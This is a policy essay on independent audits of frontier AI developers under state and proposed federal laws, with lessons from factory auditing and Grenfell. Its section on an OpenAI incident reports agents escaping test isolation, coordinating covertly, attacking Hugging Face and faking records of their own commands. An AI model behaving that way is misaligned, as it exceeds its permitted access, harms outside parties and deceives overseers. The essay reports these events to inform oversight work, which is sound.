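California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) in September 2025, and New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months later. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York allows 72 hours. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the law firm DLA Piper, finds them very similar in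 scope and substance. One difference is that California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's does not.

The state lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends this division of labour. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report argues that this produces evidence for better rules later, without writing today's guesses into law.

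SB 53 is much better at securing trust than verification. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with their own safety protocols. Legislators dropped that duty before the law passed. The state can still learn of a broken promise from an employee, an incident report or a contradiction between published documents, but no outsider has to examine the developer's records.

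### What an Illinois audit would reveal

Illinois restored the missing audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The act uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. OpenAI had endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later.

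DLA Piper describes the Act as the first in the country to require third-party audits of AI models. Strictly speaking, the auditor examines the developer. The Act requires a yearly audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks. Under that section, a large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of weights and the company's own use of its models
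- review the framework every year, and explain any material change within 30 days
- summarise its risk assessments, and the part outsiders played in them, when it releases a model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework

The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for this work, without redactions.

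Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes The Last Ones, AISI's small simulated network, in at least five of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed it three times out of ten in April 2026, and a newer version completed it six times in May. An auditor with the test logs could confirm that the developer made ten attempts with each version, counted the successes honestly and added the safeguards to the newer one. The auditor could also catch a developer that tested only after release, or that reported six successes as four. Without an audit, the public would probably never hear about these serious failings.

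The audit would not establish whether three successes in ten were too many, or whether ten attempts were enough. If the developer had set its threshold at nine out of ten, it could have released both versions without extra safeguards and received an equally clean report. The Act sets no minimum, so a cautious developer only makes more promises that it might break.

The ban on misleading statements brings the audit somewhat closer to checking safety. If a company calls a model low-risk while its own tests suggest the opposite, an auditor checking compliance with the ban would have to compare the claim with the test results. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely relied on a weak test might still comply.

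The audit is also limited to catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A chatbot that harms thousands of people one at a time with bad medical advice would fall outside the definition.

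A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. One completed in March 2026 would have come before all the cyber-range results described earlier. The developer must still assess each new model between audits, but the auditor may not check that work for months.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer chooses what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. The attorney general may therefore have to rely on the developer's redacted copy when deciding whether to sue the developer.

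An adverse report does not take a model off the market. A developer that breaks its own framework may have to pay up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. The harm to the developer's reputation could be much greater if the published version of the report makes the failure clear.

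### California approves the auditors

California has not yet required any AI developer to undergo an independent audit. One possible reason is that AI auditing barely exists as a profession and lacks agreed standards, according to business groups that opposed AB 1405 and are quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis. In September 2026 the state passed two laws meant to help build an AI auditing profession.

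Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An applicant will have to show that it can assess the risks of an AI system, and describe the tests and measures it proposes to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO, for example for misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. These provisions are more modest than the description in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which says that the law establishes independent evaluations to help keep AI safe.

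Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The law says that it is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must say so on its website. California will therefore attest to the assessor's expertise but not to the product, so a company would be wrong to advertise a model as "state-approved" because an approved IVO examined it.

The June version of the bill, which the Assembly committee analysed, was more ambitious. It would have created a commission to write two kinds of standard for AI systems: a "minimum compliance standard" covering what state law requires, and an "advanced safety standard" going substantially further. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard, and would have had to be able to verify that a system's risk was appropriate for its purpose and would remain so. Supporters such as the Omidyar Network liked having the state set the goals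 and independent experts check the results. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also warned that the commission's standards might become binding in practice without the usual safeguards for making regulations.

Legislators removed the commission and both standards. As a result, two approved IVOs could examine the same system with different methods and disagree about whether its risks were acceptable, and no state standard would settle the disagreement. The law provides for working groups to help identify standards, so this may improve.

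SB 813 has no compute threshold, and its definition of AI covers both a program that sorts job applications and a frontier chatbot. An IVO therefore does not need to count operations before it begins verifying, and a developer gains nothing under this law by keeping a training run small.

#### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 also covers lawsuits claiming that an AI system caused harm. The fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so the court can consider the audit, but the audit does not settle the case.

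Suppose a hospital's AI program recommends a dangerous dose and the patient sues the program's maker, which had paid an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess it. The maker could present the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The patient's lawyers could reply that the IVO tested an earlier version, or never tested doses for children. If the audit had warned about the fault and the maker did nothing, the audit would probably help the patient's case more than the maker's.

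American courts already treat industry practice in much the same way. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs lacked working radios that could have picked up weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly hold an AI developer liable even if it passed the usual audit, because the industry's usual practice may leave out a sensible precaution.

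This arrangement gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, but an audit does not give them immunity. The arrangement's effect is hard to predict because the agency has not yet identified any standards and courts will have to decide how much weight each audit deserves.

#### The companion registry

AB 1405, signed the same day, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This is a compliance audit, even when the controls exist for safety. A safety assessment unrelated to any state requirement would apparently not count.

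Auditors register without an examination. They supply their business details, certifications, the laws they audit against and the procedures they use, and they may black out trade secrets in those procedures. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules.

The requirements for the audit report are more useful to anyone who relies on it. The auditor must set out the scope, the results and the evidence behind them, and describe any important gaps in its access or information. A reader of a good report could therefore tell whether the auditor tested the safeguards and found that they held, or only read a document saying so. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company that paid for it, and the company does not have to publish it.

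### Two proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both proposals go beyond the state laws by having a verifier judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it.

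#### The Great American AI Act

Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license IVOs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to retain one. The IVO would check compliance with the framework and assess whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

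*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom, which developed the IVO idea, argues that SB 53 and RAISE leave developers "grading their own homework" and compares independent verification to a crash test. The criticism of the two state laws is fair, but the comparison overstates what an IVO would do. In a crash test, every car hits the same barrier at the same speed, whereas an IVO would assess a company's framework and procedures using methods that the IVO had proposed and the government had approved.

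There is no agreed equivalent of the barrier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and find risks that a company missed. It also warns that researchers still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An IVO might therefore have to certify claims that nobody knows how to establish.

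The draft would also override, for three years, state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, but Illinois could lose its audit requirement before anyone knew whether the federal replacement worked. The draft remains a discussion document, and Obernolte and Trahan have included its ideas on verification in the FRONTIER Act.

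#### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill separates the two questions and sometimes assigns them to different verifiers. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has a model above 10²⁶ operations and that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. The bill would improve on the Illinois approach by having a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not pass simply by promising very little.

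A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to report the change. This schedule suits AI much better than a yearly audit.

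Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that its test is whether a developer's framework would be adequate if followed, and that it doesn't write into law technical standards that would soon go out of date.

What counts as adequate is more troubling. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model passes if

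probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe < expected benefits

If a model's expected benefits were $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass as long as the probability of catastrophe was below 10%. Few people would call a 9% chance of such a catastrophe safe. The IVO would also have to forecast benefits, which safety tests do not measure, and the people who benefited might not be the people harmed. The wording would let a very dangerous model pass if it were useful enough, though regulations could interpret the definition more cautiously.

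A developer that received an unfavourable assessment would not automatically have to stop. It would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would then give its opinion on the response. The penalties in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day, are for failures such as not retaining an IVO, refusing access or misreporting. They don't apply directly to inadequate safeguards, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

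Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a stricter system. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for the government to block models that fail, as it does with unsafe aircraft. Blocking a release would prevent harm, whereas a report only provides a warning. But a mistaken test result would also have much worse consequences, which is a serious objection while the tests are this unreliable.

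Under SB 813, an IVO's assessment would have a different legal effect from an audit. The bill protects the IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. It does not give the developer this immunity. The argument for protecting the IVO is that a small auditor could not survive a claim for billions of dollars and might refuse the work. But victims could rarely sue a verifier for carelessness.

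The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Whether this would strengthen oversight depends on the company. A very large developer would face an assessment of adequacy that no state requires, but a developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would avoid the yearly audit it would have faced in Illinois.

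On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that it was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind. The bill had not come to a vote by then, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only its introduction on 23 July and referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

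### Who checks the compute figure

None of these laws requires anyone to count chips or re-run part of a training job. The EU has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, a developer's technical documents must state the training compute, and the Commission can demand those documents and fine a company for false information. The Commission could ask for the records behind a suspicious figure, but the Act does not provide for routine checks.

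The American laws rely on the developer to work out whether it has crossed 10²⁶ operations. In Illinois, a large developer must file a statement that identifies the company, its offices, owners and contacts, but not the compute behind any model. The FRONTIER Act's registration form would contain the same items. Tests based on revenue and spending are easier to check because accountants already audit those figures, but a company that meets them is still exempt if none of its models crosses the compute threshold.

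This matters mainly for developers near the threshold, since a model like GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10²⁷ operations, is clearly covered. The Illinois definition includes the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, but it does not mention failed runs or the training of a teacher model, and it prescribes no method of counting. A developer that underestimated its compute by 30%, an error the European Commission would tolerate under its own rules, could put a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations at 8.4 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the Act did not apply.

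An Illinois auditor could probably find such a mistake by asking for records of chip use, but a developer that believes it is below the threshold never has to hire an auditor.

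## Keeping the verifier independent and competent

An auditor with full access to a developer's chip records could probably spot an understated compute figure in a few days. But it might not report it, because the developer pays its fees and can hire another auditor next year. It might also send staff who don't know what the records should look like.

Suppose 10 in every 100 models have a serious fault, and a good test finds 95% of those faults. If an auditor reports everything the test finds, a model that passes has about a 1 in 180 chance of being faulty. If the auditor hides half of what it finds, the chance rises to about 1 in 18. An honest auditor that runs the test badly and finds only half of the faults raises the chance by about as much. People who rely on the certificates cannot tell these auditors apart, since every pass looks the same.

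### Public agencies, treaty bodies and private firms

| | Government agency | International body | Private auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can build specialist teams, but usually pays less than AI companies | Recruits from many countries, but rival states must accept its staff | Can hire quickly and specialise, from a small pool of people |
| Access | Whatever the law allows, sometimes including secret intelligence | Whatever the treaty allows and the host state permits | Whatever the contract allows |
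| Conflicts of interest | May want its own country's companies to succeed | Depends on member states for money and political support | Depends on AI companies for fees, access or future work |
| Power to compel | Can demand documents, fine companies and block products, if lawmakers agree | Can report a violation, but states must enforce the rules | Can only refuse to approve or resign |

An expert verifier can achieve little without power, as the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, found in 1993. Its analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, so the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The agency could only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb 13 years later.

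Governments can combine these arrangements. Illinois, for example, legally requires an audit but leaves the work to a private firm. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists other proposals, such as a single semi-independent testing body and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. When private firms do the checking, much depends on who chooses and pays them.

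### An experiment with factory auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports the results to the state regulator. The rules barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

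Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement. Over two years they studied 473 factories, about half of which they chose at random for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
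- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

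The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from honest audits and made the largest cuts, but many remained above the limits, so compliance rates did not reflect most of the benefit.

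Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the gains might fade after two years if the engineers doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### What AI regulators could copy

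The central pool would transfer most easily. Governments could charge every large developer a levy and pay auditors from it, so an auditor would not lose income by reporting a fault. Brundage and colleagues argue that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because an auditor may still worry about being rehired. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

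Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would work less well if there are only a handful of developers and auditors. The same pairs would meet every few years, and both sides would have reasons to stay on good terms. An auditor also needs months to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex clients for more than a year at a time.

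Ordinary independence rules are also hard to apply in such a small market. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to share an auditor, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit or more clients outside frontier AI.

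Repeat checks would still be useful. If an auditor falsified five of an audit's 50 test results, a second team that repeated ten tests at random would have a 69% chance of rechecking at least one of the five. The second team would need the same access to secrets, which would make developers nervous.

Paying verifiers for accuracy would be the hardest to copy. Two competent engineers should get similar readings of the dust in factory smoke because there is a definite amount to measure, but two examiners of an AI model may reach different results. Paying them to agree might encourage both to run the same shallow test. A regulator could reasonably use accuracy pay for counting chips or checking records, but not for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable.

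### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in one flat spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with Reynobond 55 PE, an aluminium panel with a plastic core, over insulation that was mostly Celotex RS5000 with some Kingspan K15. All three products had certificates from respected organisations.

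The British Board of Agrément (BBA) had issued certificates for the panels and K15. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council inspectors, had issued them for both kinds of insulation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, found that such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool". Heath, who covered the hearings for *Inside Housing*, reported that contractors and building control officers said they trusted the products because of their BBA certificates.

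That trust in the certificates was misplaced. Builders could either rivet the panels to a wall or fold them into trays called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. Tests had shown that the cassettes burned much more dangerously, but the manufacturer, Arconic, withheld those results from the BBA, whose certificate covered both versions.

Celotex's insulation had passed a fire test as part of a complete mock wall, but the company had added fire-resistant boards to the wall and left them out of its description. Even an honest pass would have applied only to that wall, which had cement-based panels on the outside, and not to the same insulation behind plastic-cored panels. An AI developer could mislead customers in the same way by advertising an audit of its chatbot while selling other companies the underlying model without the chatbot's filters.

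The Inquiry blamed the manufacturers for systematic dishonesty, but concluded that the dishonesty had succeeded largely because the BBA was incompetent and too willing to accommodate its customers. The BBA needed to attract and keep those customers while judging their products rigorously, and it failed to manage the conflict. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which was supposed to supervise certification bodies, relied too much on their candour.

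Building control, the last check, had similar problems. In England, a developer could choose between the council's inspectors and private ones, so both had a commercial reason to keep applicants happy. At Grenfell, the inspectors worked for the council that owned the tower. The surveyor, who was overworked and poorly trained, did not properly examine the cladding design, but the council still certified the completed work in July 2016. He was a public employee, so taking inspection away from private companies would not have been enough.

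According to The Construction Index, the Inquiry recommended a state regulator that would take over product certification from the commercial sector. In 2025, the British government accepted the need for a single regulator but did not want it to issue certificates, because it would then have to police its own decisions. A government agency that both approved AI models and investigated their failures would have the same conflict of interest.

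### Four levels of assurance

Certificates would mislead fewer people if they showed how much the auditor had trusted the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show this. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it could miss | Cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
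| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of querying versions of one system, with some internal documents | Most of what the company tells it | Hidden models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, compute records and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
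| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent monitoring by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and physical tests of chips | Very little about the company, but still the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 |

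Under this scheme, an AAL-1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of testing, it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor could say that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to exploit any gap.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable because much of the technology they require does not exist in a usable form. AAL-3 requires a trustworthy account of all the company's computing, backed by something like a proof of training. AAL-4 also requires records and chips that resist tampering by their owner. The dates depend on large investments soon, and 2027 looks optimistic because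 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype of their training proof for large models only by mid-2029.

The organisational obstacles may be just as hard to overcome. At AAL-3, the company would have to let outsiders examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company would have to pay those outsiders. Few companies would agree to that voluntarily.

Auditors also need supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would write standards for government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. That board reported that about 46% of the financial audits it reviewed in 2023 had a serious deficiency, usually too little evidence for the auditor's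 opinion. It deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure is not typical of the profession. An equivalent body for AI would need to reopen files and repeat tests. Otherwise it could end up relying on auditors' candour, as the British accreditation service did.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype never intended for release. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

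OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had recently called for companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The team published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI released its own account the same day.

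The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions for the investigation. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage spread, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the investigation supports only part of what OpenAI told the public.

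#### Whose data, whose money, whose model

OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some duplicates, from a broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that sent them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. This was a good check for omissions, though OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

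METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free credits, worth about $400,000, to use its models. The credits created a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would have, because METR could spend them only on the investigation. But the investigators depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence. They could analyse the transcripts quickly only because OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold.

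The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. METR reports that Sol made errors, such as leaving a lot of data out of an early chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that Sol had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

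Using another company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines would have avoided that, though it might have made more mistakes. Running two unrelated models and comparing their answers for disagreements would have been safer than relying on either one alone.

Some of the evidence was also suspect, since agents had faked records of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could have missed better ones.

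#### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

METR also admits that it needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced its drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. American air-crash investigators have less reason to worry, because they can demand evidence by law and publish without the airline's approval.

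The report gave the public a detailed and often unflattering account that OpenAI alone might not have provided. It also discusses its limits, which makes it more useful than a certificate that doesn't. But OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and could have refused the investigation.

### Cost, capture and false reassurance

A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, which is hard to call excessive. But METR's computing alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expected for an entire AAL-1 audit. Skilled people may be even harder to find than money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Automated checks could reduce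 the work, but auditors would then have to check the automation.

Capture, in which auditors come to share the interests of the company they check, is a more serious objection. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Chiodo warned that people who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

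But auditors who stay outside learn less. Chiodo himself thinks they need access to people more than to documents. Brundage and colleagues would limit capture by banning lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and requiring a waiting period when people move between the two. Long waiting periods are difficult in such a small field. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, for example, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California emergency office that receives incident reports under the law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent company employees could work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor.

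Amodei would let Anthropic redact secret or legally protected information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Edwards doubts that a company can separate the two, because it redacts for political and commercial reasons. A public body that received the full report could settle disputes over redactions without publishing trade secrets.

The hardest objection to answer is that verification could give false reassurance. CDT warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, and cites a 2021 New York City law on automated hiring tools. The law requires audits for bias, but it appears to have changed little because its scope is narrow. Employers largely decide whether it covers their tools, and researchers who examined 391 employers found audit reports from only 18.

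Supporters of private auditing can reply that without it, the public usually has only the company's word. That is a good reason to have audits, but not to trust every certificate. Companies could be required to state the assurance level and the main exclusions wherever they advertise an audit, so that customers also see its limits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason.
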